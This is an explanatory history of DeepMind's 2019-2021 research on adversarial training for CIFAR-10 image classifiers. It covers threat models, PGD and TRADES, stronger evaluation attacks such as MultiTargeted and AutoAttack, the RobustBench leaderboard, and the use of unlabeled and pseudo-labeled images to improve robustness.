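# Adversarial training with unlabeled and generated data at DeepMind, 2019 to 2021

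## Adversarial training and the measurement of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. A change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Adversarial training is the standard defence. At every training step, a search procedure alters the training images to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network then trains on the altered images. Between 2019 and 2021, a group of researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, studied how much they could improve this method with more data, larger networks and better training recipes. They tested mainly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. By 2021, their best networks correctly classified about 66% of its test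 images under attack and about 90% of the unaltered images.

Most of the people behind this work belonged to DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. In a March 2019 post, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues treated the failures of trained models as bugs, meaning behaviour that departs from a system's specification. They wanted to search efficiently for inputs on which a model violates its specification, to train models that satisfy it, and to prove formally that they do. Robustness to small changes in the input was one such specification. For training, they focused on interval bound propagation, which yields a guarantee by passing a box containing every permitted input through the network layer by layer. Adversarial training yields no guarantee, but Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) noted in *Uncovering the Limits of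 Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that the robustness it showed under attack was still higher than what certified methods could guarantee.

### Threat models and the two accuracies

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers per image. Image files store each number as a brightness level from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1.

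Any claim about robustness needs a threat model, the set of changes that an attacker may make. Without limits, an attacker could replace a cat with a truck, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The usual threat model for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image, each by at most ε = 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. The largest single change is the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, and the permitted images form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original. An ℓ2 threat model instead bounds the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), commonly at 128/255, about 0.5.

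Neither ball contains the other. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 is within the ℓ∞ ball, but its Euclidean length is about 1.74, which puts it far outside the ℓ2 ball. The ℓ2 ball includes perturbations that change only one value by half the full range, which the ℓ∞ ball excludes. Under both models, the attacker normally knows the whole network, including its weights.

These radii are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, that researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball. They also call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker could also rotate an image or shift its colours.

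Changing a single input by 3% has little effect, but changing thousands of inputs at once can change a classifier's answer. This is easiest to see with a linear score. Suppose a classifier computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ and answers "cat" when s is positive. To lower s, the attacker subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative weight. The change to input i lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the whole score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the mean absolute weight is 0.02, the sum is 3,072 × 0.02 = 61.44, and with ε = 8/255 the score falls by 61.44 × 8/255, or about 1.93. An image that originally scored 1.5 would then have a negative score, and the classifier would no longer answer "cat".

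Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If every weight has size 0.02 and a coin flip decides the direction of each change, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.035, about 55 times less than under an attacker's change. This is why a network can perform well on grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker. Deep networks are not linear, but they are often close to it within such a small ball, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. Kohli and colleagues illustrated the effect with a photograph of a three-toed sloth, which a network recognised with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 per pixel, or two brightness levels, the network classified it as a race car with the same confidence.

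Researchers in this field measure a classifier's clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. These perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

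### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how badly the network's prediction for an image x fits the correct label y. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

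min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the threat model and δ is the perturbation. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss for a given image and set of weights. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. Earlier defences had often targeted one known attack. If training brought this objective close to zero, the network would resist attacks within S by any method.

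Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The search starts at a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

δ ← proj_S( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

The gradient ∇_δ L gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 3,072 values would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign and moves every value by the same step α. The projection then returns any value that has left the ball to the nearest permitted one. For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps with α = 2 and ε = 8, measured in brightness levels. Suppose a pixel's red value was 100 in the original and is now 107. If the gradient there is positive, the step takes the value to 109 and the projection brings it back to the limit of 108. If the gradient is negative, the value goes to 105. Discarding the size of the gradient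 is consistent with the linear example, where the best attack moved every input by the full ε however small its weight.

After finding the perturbation, the trainer holds it fixed and adjusts the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the altered image with its correct label. The next time the image comes up, the trainer searches for a new perturbation, because the old one was computed for weights that have since changed. Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

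Robustness depends heavily on how well the training attack searches for adversarial perturbations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. Networks trained against FGSM alone at ε = 8 learned to resist only the narrow range of perturbations it produces and had no robustness against PGD. Gowal, Qin and colleagues, who used ten PGD steps, warned that training with fewer than seven often produces networks that only appear robust, unless the trainer takes special care.

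### A network that was robust on its training images

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. Mądry and colleagues considered the result significant but "still far from satisfactory", and expected larger networks to improve it.

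Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that the network's robust accuracy on its training images was, by contrast, close to 100%. The optimisation had worked, in that PGD had found harmful perturbations and the network had adapted to them for nearly all of the 50,000 training images, but this robustness did not carry over to new images. DeepMind's later work tried to reduce this failure to generalise, encouraged in part by a theoretical argument that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification. Another sign of the problem was robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

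Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error exactly into the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so that a permitted perturbation can push them across. By the figures above, Mądry and colleagues' network has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, so more than three quarters of its robust error comes from images that it classifies correctly when they are not attacked.

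From this decomposition Zhang and colleagues derived a training loss, TRADES, that addresses the two errors separately. In the form that Gowal, Qin and colleagues use for many classes, it reads:

L_TRADES = cross-entropy( f(x), y ) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )

Here f(x) is the network's list of ten class probabilities for the image. The cross-entropy term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of the unmodified image, so it is small when the clean prediction is right and confident. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The maximum is taken over the permitted perturbations, and PGD again searches for the one that changes the prediction most. The factor β sets the weight of the KL term relative to the cross-entropy term. Setting β = 0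 gives ordinary training, while a very large β favours a network that is perfectly stable but useless because it gives the same output for every input.

Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only perturbed images, each with its label. In TRADES, the label y appears only in the cross-entropy term. The KL term compares two of the network's predictions, so trainers can compute it for unlabelled images.

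Zhang and colleagues also gave an example in which the two accuracies conflict. Points lie on a line between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips from each interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the flips makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can always fool it because every point is within reach of a flip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and perturbations don't increase its error. The example proves that a trade-off is possible, but I would not apply it directly to photographs. Its correct labels change within the perturbation radius, and researchers chose the CIFAR-10 radius to avoid that.

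### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

An attack proves that an image is vulnerable if it finds a perturbation that fools the network. If it finds none, either none exists or the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy counts the image as robust whichever is true, so it can only equal or exceed the true value. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing the true value is intractable in general, and NP-hard for ℓp balls even with single-layer networks. Certification methods give lower bounds, but these are usually too loose to show much about how robust the network is. Researchers therefore report upper bounds, which are tighter when the attack is stronger.

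*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018), an earlier DeepMind paper, distinguishes the true adversarial risk, which is the expected loss under the worst permitted perturbation, from the surrogate risk, which is the expected loss under the perturbations a particular attack finds. The paper calls the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. A defence can score well because few adversarial examples exist or because the ones that exist are hard to find. The second case commonly takes the form of gradient masking, where the gradients vanish or give no useful direction, so a search like PGD stalls even though adversarial examples lie nearby.

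To get past masked gradients, they used SPSA, a search that doesn't use the network's gradients. It compares the network's outputs for two copies of the image, one with a small random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the best direction in which to change the image. The published defences did badly against it. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to shift each incoming image towards the kind found in the training data, had kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 against perturbations built for the undefended classifier, but kept at most 10% under SPSA.

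Some defences failed without any special search. A denoising network had won a NIPS competition for adversarial defences, and in Uesato and colleagues' replication it kept 75% accuracy at ε = 2 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. That test, too, used perturbations built for the classifier without its denoiser. When they ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy was 0%. Another entry resized and padded each image at random so that the attacker could not know which version the classifier would receive. Averaging the gradient over the random choices reduced its accuracy from 36% to about 1%.

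Adversarial training held up under SPSA. Uesato and colleagues' own adversarially trained network had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and the share of images on which PGD failed but SPSA succeeded was only 0.2%. They called the evidence "far from conclusive", but it was much stronger than the evidence for any other defence in the comparison, and it gave the group a reason to build on adversarial training. Defences in general still had a poor record. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines from researchers at several institutions, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence.

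### MultiTargeted and AutoAttack

One remedy was to use better search procedures. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) addressed a weakness in the quantity PGD maximises. A classifier gives each class a score, or logit, and picks the class with the highest. An attacker would naturally try to raise the margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, because the attack succeeds once the margin is positive. But the wrong class with the highest logit at the starting point may never be able to overtake the correct class inside the ball. The search then moves towards that class and gets stuck.

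Their MultiTargeted attack targets a different wrong class in each run, raising that class's logit relative to the correct one. In their example, a linear classifier with three classes and one input, only one wrong class can overtake the correct class, and half of the possible starting points lead the ordinary search towards the other wrong class. Two random starts therefore succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%, while MultiTargeted, with one run per wrong class, always succeeds. They proved that this holds in general for linear classifiers and convex threat models. There is no such proof for deep networks, and they could construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better. But on the public leaderboards for two CIFAR-10 models, MultiTargeted was the strongest attack of its time. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 44.03% and that of the TRADES network to 53.07%, the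 latter at ε = 0.031, slightly below 8/255.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove the evaluator's judgement from the process entirely. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their Auto-PGD begins with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled.

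The trouble with cross-entropy is one of arithmetic. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant would change none of the network's decisions, yet it can bring the gradient back, and with it the attack. One CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30% still had 79.67% after Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which would have made it almost perfectly robust. Its accuracy under Croce and Hein's full set of attacks was 40.22%. They therefore added a loss that rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

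DLR = − (z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

The ratio divides the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so scaling all the logits by the same factor doesn't change it.

AutoAttack, the resulting suite, runs Auto-PGD twice, once on the cross-entropy loss and once on a targeted version of the DLR loss with nine target classes. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as not robust if any of the four attacks succeeds, and the user has no parameters to tune. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. They measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one network, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more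 than 30 in eight. One network with a published robust accuracy of 66.9% had only 26.93% under AutoAttack. The figures for networks from plain adversarial training typically dropped by only two to five points.

Successive measurements of Mądry and colleagues' network show how an upper bound tightens. The last two rows are for the version they released publicly, which has a clean accuracy of 87.14%.

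| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | Mądry and colleagues |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | Croce and Hein |
| MultiTargeted | 44.03% | Gowal and colleagues |

Two attacks of rather different design give accuracies within a hundredth of a point of each other, so the true value is plausibly not far below 44%, though the measured figure remains an upper bound. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test that every new defence should pass, and later work supports their decision to combine losses. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared several losses across robust networks and found none that was reliable by itself. Switching from cross-entropy to a margin-type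 loss within a single run lowered the measured accuracy by about another point on average.

### The MART network and the problem of comparison

DeepMind's own experiments soon showed that a weak attack can overstate a network's robustness. In their 2020 study, Gowal, Qin and colleagues evaluated networks with a combination of attacks they called AA+MT, which runs the two Auto-PGD attacks with five restarts of 100 steps each, then MultiTargeted with ten restarts of 200 steps. They trained one network, a WRN-70-16 (a Wide ResNet with 70 layers and a width multiplier of 16), with additional unlabeled images and MART, a loss related to TRADES that treats misclassified training examples differently from correctly classified ones. Its robust accuracy was 71.08% under 20-step PGD, then a common test in the literature, but 60.63% under the stronger AA+MT.

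The best published network at that time had 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Measured by PGD alone, the MART network would have appeared to improve on it by more than eleven points, but the real improvement was about one point. The training loss had unintentionally produced moderate gradient masking. This is harder to guard against than masking from a denoiser or a random resizing step, which a reader can spot in the description of the method.

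Weak attacks overestimate robustness by different amounts for different networks, so subtracting the same few points from every old figure does not correct for them. Another pair of networks from the same study shows this. Both used adversarial training with the same additional images, and they differed only in the loss that guided the search for perturbations during training. Under a 40-step PGD attack they were practically equal, at 61.46% for the network trained with cross-entropy and 61.53% for the one trained with the margin loss. Under the stronger AA+MT attack, the cross-entropy network was about three points better, at 58.41% against 55.18%.

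A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the attack is named, and figures from different attacks do not belong in the same ranking. This applies even within DeepMind's own series of papers. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues reported many of their 2019 results against a 20-step iterative version of FGSM, to match earlier papers. They used MultiTargeted, which was much stronger in their own tests, only for their later experiments. AutoAttack and AA+MT, however, give similar results. For two networks that Gowal, Qin and colleagues checked, AutoAttack gave 53.42% and 59.53%, and AA+MT gave 53.38% and 59.47%. A difference of a few hundredths of a point between papers that use these two attacks is therefore not evidence that one defence is better than another.

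### RobustBench

In October 2020 Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced RobustBench, which made AutoAttack a common standard for comparing defences. It keeps separate leaderboards for each dataset and threat model, with ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. The maintainers rerun the evaluation rather than rely on submitted figures.

The maintainers also restrict which classifiers may enter the leaderboard. A classifier must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation procedure while it classifies. PixelDefend and the random resizing defence would both fail these conditions. The maintainers concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since a legitimate defence could also be random. They preferred a reliable measurement for a narrower class of models, and offered to relax the rules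 once someone finds a standard test for the excluded ones.

Each entry shows its clean accuracy, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest any attack has produced. Another column flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, so that others can try attacks designed for that defence. In a revised edition of the paper that covers entries up to March 2021, DeepMind held the first three places for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. The leading network had an accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%, which came from DeepMind's own AA+MT evaluation.

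The leaderboard also marks entries trained on external data, meaning images from outside the benchmark's own training set, because additional images give a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. Samples from a generator trained only on that set do not count as external data, so DeepMind's third-placed network, which used a million synthetic images, was not marked. Comparisons of training methods need to stay within one of the two categories and preferably use networks of equal size, since the leaderboard ranks small and very large networks together.

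*VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, but points out that the benchmark lists only robust models. Without ordinarily trained networks for comparison, a clean accuracy of 92% at the top of the table looks excellent, even though ordinary networks had reached 96% by 2019.

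## Unlabeled images in place of labeled ones, 2018 to 2019

By 2018, adversarial training could make a network robust on nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images, but on fewer than half of the test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues suggested that 50,000 training images might be too few. They proved only that, in a simplified classification problem, learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the algorithm. In May and June 2019, DeepMind and three other groups independently published work on whether the additional examples need labels. Web searches return millions of unlabeled images, but labeling them takes human time.

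### The Gaussian model

In the simplified problem, each example x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Examples with label +1 scatter around an unknown vector μ, the class mean, and examples with label −1 scatter around −μ:

x = y · μ + σ · z

Here z is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each of the d coordinates, and σ sets its size. The learner has to estimate μ. An obvious rule is to multiply each training example by its label, which turns all of them into noisy copies of μ, and then take the average:

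w = (1/n) · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ)

To classify a new example, the learner computes the score w · x and answers with its sign.

Schmidt and colleagues considered class means of length √d and noise up to a constant times d^(1/4). Under these conditions, one labeled example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For a robust error of at most 1% against ℓ∞ perturbations of a fixed size ε, the averaging rule needs on the order of ε²√d examples. Other algorithms need almost as many, since with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error of any algorithm is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, close to that of random guessing.

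An example shows where the extra demand comes from. Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of μ equals 1, σ = 10 and ε = 0.5. A single coordinate is almost useless because the noise is ten times as large as the signal, but all 10,000 together separate the classes very well. If the learner knew μ exactly, the score of a positive example would average 10,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. An attacker who lowers every coordinate by 0.5 reduces the average score to 5,000, which is still five standard deviations above zero. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the only difficulty is estimating μ well enough.

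With one labeled example, each weight in w is 1 plus noise of size 10. The score of a new positive example still averages about 10,000, but its standard deviation is about 10,050, so the classifier is wrong about 16% of the time. An attacker can lower any linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here the average absolute weight is about 8, almost all of it noise, so the attacker can subtract about 40,000 from a score that averages about 10,000, and the robust error is about 99.9%. The noise in the weights mostly cancels out on a clean example, but under attack every noisy weight lowers the score.

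Averaging 100 labeled examples reduces the noise in each weight from 10 to 1. The standard deviation of the score falls to about 1,414, and the attacker can subtract only about 5,830 from the score. The attacked score is then, on average, almost three standard deviations above zero, so the robust error is about 0.16%. If the noise starts lower, at σ = 6.5, one labeled example brings the clean error down to 1%, as in the theorem, but robust accuracy stays near zero.

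The lower bound for all algorithms comes from a different argument, in which μ is random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. After one example with σ = 10, the learner's best estimate of μ is typically about 0.1 per coordinate, and about 0.4 in the largest of the 10,000. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can subtract this whole estimate from every positive example and add it to every negative one. The two classes then look identical given what the learner knows, so no rule can beat guessing. Schmidt and colleagues' formula puts the robust error at 49.7% or more. The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with d. It doesn't determine how many the best algorithm would need at this dimension, because the formula's lower bound on the error falls below 2% with two examples.

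They also found that the amount of additional data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. The gap can disappear when every coordinate is either +1 or −1, because a classifier can round each coordinate to the nearer value, which removes any perturbation smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robust classification, although linear classifiers without the rounding still need many. Rounding helped on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

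The evidence for photographs was empirical. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of several datasets, including SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 was too small to show where either accuracy would level off.

### Replacing labels with guesses

The averaging rule uses a label only to determine whether to add or subtract an example, and a mediocre classifier can supply that label. Suppose the learner has one labeled example and 200 unlabeled ones. It builds the 16%-error classifier from the labeled example, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the other 200, and averages those 200 examples using their pseudo-labels.

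About 84% of the pseudo-labels are right and contribute +μ to the average, while the 16% that are wrong contribute −μ. The average therefore keeps 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 of the signal. The noise falls to 10/√200, or about 0.71 per coordinate. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.96, compared with 1 for the average of 100 correctly labeled examples, and the robust error is about 0.23%.

| Information used | Mean score | Standard deviation | Attacker's reduction | Robust error |
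|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 labeled example | 10,000 | 10,050 | 40,100 | 99.9% |
| 100 labeled examples | 10,000 | 1,414 | 5,830 | 0.16% |
| 1 labeled, 200 pseudo-labeled | 6,850 | 986 | 4,050 | 0.23% |
| μ known exactly | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.00003% |

More generally, if a share e of the pseudo-labels is wrong, m pseudo-labeled examples are worth about m(1 − 2e)² labeled ones. Here, the 200 pseudo-labeled examples are worth 200 × 0.68², or about 92, labeled ones. Wrong pseudo-labels multiply the number of examples needed by a factor that does not grow with the dimension.

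Uesato and colleagues proved a general version of this as their Theorem 1. Take a class mean of length √d and noise of at most d^(1/4)/32. With one labeled example and m unlabeled ones, the pseudo-label average has, with high probability, a robust error of at most 1% if

m ≥ c · ε²√d

for a fixed constant c. Apart from the constant, this is the number of labeled examples that Schmidt and colleagues' rule needed.

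For d = 10,000, the noise condition allows σ to be at most 0.31, so the theorem does not cover the worked example. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves a parallel theorem that covers noise as large as d^(1/4) when d is large enough. Because of its constant, that theorem would require 7,200 unlabeled examples to guarantee a robust error of 0.1% here, although direct calculation shows that 300 are more than enough.

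Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reached a similar result without pseudo-labels. Their method finds the direction in which the unlabeled examples vary most, which is close to the line through μ and −μ. The single labeled example then shows which end is positive. Their proof requires on the order of d unlabeled examples, many more than √d.

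All three theorems use the Gaussian model, in which, as Carmon and colleagues pointed out, a sufficiently accurate classifier is also robust. The model describes only a shortage of data. If clean and robust accuracy conflict on photographs for some other reason, the theorems give no grounds to expect that unlabeled images will resolve the conflict.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues called their method for real images unsupervised adversarial training, or UAT. It starts from an upper bound on the robust error:

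P( f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ in S ) ≤ P( f(x) ≠ y ) + P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for some δ in S )

In this formula, f(x) is the class that the network predicts. The first term on the right is the classification loss, the chance that the network misclassifies a clean image. The second is the smoothness loss, the chance that some permitted perturbation changes the prediction. The smoothness loss resembles the boundary error that TRADES is based on, except that it also counts images that the network already misclassifies. Because it counts those images too, the formula is an inequality and the second term contains no label.

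The smoothness loss is larger than the classification loss on test images, so Uesato and colleagues wanted to reduce it with unlabeled images and use the labeled ones to reduce the classification loss. They tried two training losses for the unlabeled images. As before, f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities.

UAT-OT, for "online targets", penalises any change in the network's own predictions:

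L_OT = E₍ₓ₎ [ max over δ in S of KL( f̄(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

The bar marks a frozen copy of the current network. Training changes only the prediction for the perturbed image, so that it matches the prediction for the clean one. Without the frozen copy, the network learned to give every class the same probability on unlabeled images. These predictions did not change when the images were perturbed, but test accuracy stayed close to chance.

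UAT-FT, for "fixed targets", works like the pseudo-label average in the Gaussian model. An ordinary, non-robust classifier first trains on the labeled images and assigns one pseudo-label ŷ(x) to each unlabeled image. Adversarial training then treats the pseudo-labels as if they were true:

L_FT = E₍ₓ₎ [ max over δ in S of cross-entropy( f(x + δ), ŷ(x) ) ]

This exploits the fact that ordinary training generalises much better than adversarial training. The ordinary classifier labels clean images well, and the robust network learns to predict the same labels throughout the perturbation ball around each one.

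UAT++ combines the two:

L_UAT++ = L_AT( labeled and pseudo-labeled images ) + λ · L_OT

L_AT is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training loss, and λ was 5 in all experiments. To save computation, UAT++ searched for a perturbation once per image and used it in both terms. The two terms affected overfitting differently. Networks trained with UAT-FT reached almost 100% robust accuracy on their training images, while those trained with the online-target term stayed below 80% on the same schedule.

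### Tests with few labels

To compare labeled and unlabeled images fairly, Uesato and colleagues hid some of the labels in CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10 they kept 4,000 labels and gave UAT up to 32,000 unlabeled training images. On SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and added up to 60,000 unlabeled images. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for SVHN. As an upper reference, they trained a network with the true labels for all the images.

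| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| UAT++ with added unlabeled images | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| All images with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

These are robust accuracies under 20-step FGSM. The attack is weak, but that matters less here because the main comparison is between networks trained with and without the same labels.

The paper states that UAT++ captured 97.6% of the improvement from the additional labeled images on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on SVHN. Those percentages are close to the ratios of the final accuracies, 54.1/55.5 and 84.4/86.2, which include accuracy the baseline already had. Relative to the baseline, unlabeled images provided 21.6 of the 23.0 points gained with labeled images on CIFAR-10 (about 94%) and 18.4 of 20.2 points on SVHN (about 91%). The corrected figures still support the conclusion that once a network has a few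 thousand labels, most of the benefit of more training images comes from the images themselves.

UAT-OT was the weakest variant, but still improved on the baseline by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN. It also beat virtual adversarial training (VAT) by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on SVHN. VAT is an older method that uses almost the same loss but searches for the perturbation in a single step. UAT-FT did much better than UAT-OT on CIFAR-10 when unlabeled images were plentiful, and about equally well on SVHN.

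A smaller trial under an ℓ2 threat model gave similar results. At a radius of 0.435, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47.3% to 66.3% with unlabeled images, compared with 70.3% when those images were all labeled.

UAT performed worse when it started with fewer labels, reaching 51.9% with 2,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 47.7% with 1,000. The theorem's use of a single labeled example doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10, because it relies on the Gaussian model, where one example already gives a classifier that is right 84% of the time.

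### Wrong labels and unfamiliar images

Uesato and colleagues measured how much errors in pseudo-labels matter. They trained base classifiers on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. Each classifier then labeled 16,000 other images for UAT-FT, which also received 4,000 true labels. In a second version of the experiment, they replaced the labels of randomly chosen images with random wrong ones.

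Robust accuracy hardly changed as the base classifier's error rose from 7% to 23%, and at 48% error it was still 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used no unlabeled data. Random errors did even less harm. Accuracy was nearly flat as the share of wrong labels rose from 1% to 20%, and UAT-FT kept an 8.0-point advantage when about half the labels were wrong. Ordinary training on the same pseudo-labels was much more sensitive to a poor base classifier, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each additional point of label error.

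Uesato and colleagues attributed the difference to the smoothness loss. A cat image with the pseudo-label "dog" teaches the wrong class, but it also trains the network to keep its answer constant around that image, which is still useful. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the smoothness loss. Having ten classes probably helps too. In the two-class Gaussian model, labels with 48% errors are almost worthless, but with ten classes and random errors, the correct class is still by far the most common label for each kind of image.

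Unlabeled images from a different source were a harder test. The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset (80M-TI) consists of 32-by-32-pixel pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 words. CIFAR-10 is a small subset of it, from which human labelers had removed drawings and pictures of several objects. No one had checked the rest, and most of it shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes.

Uesato and colleagues kept images whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class, then ranked them by how confidently an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier assigned them to that class. They took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class to form sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 images. About a million candidates matched the dog class but only about 50,000 matched deer or frogs, so the largest set had to repeat images for some classes.

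They also had to remove about a million near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. An initial version of the work removed only exact copies, and its robust accuracies were roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher. The gain from this leak is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

With 4,000 labels and 32,000 images from the 200,000-image web set, UAT++ reached 48.6%, compared with 54.1% when the unlabeled images came from CIFAR-10. The web images provided about three quarters of the benefit of the CIFAR-10 images.

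### The 2019 record on CIFAR-10

In these tests unlabeled images made up for missing labels. To improve on the best existing networks, they had to help even when all 50,000 labeled images were used. Uesato and colleagues trained UAT++ on all of CIFAR-10 together with the web images, and tested it against both 20-step FGSM and MultiTargeted attacks.

| Method | Layers | Web images | Clean | 20-step FGSM | MultiTargeted |
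|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, reimplemented | 34 | None | 87.08% | 52.93% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 34 | None | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++ | 34 | 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++ | 34 | 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++ | 34 | 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
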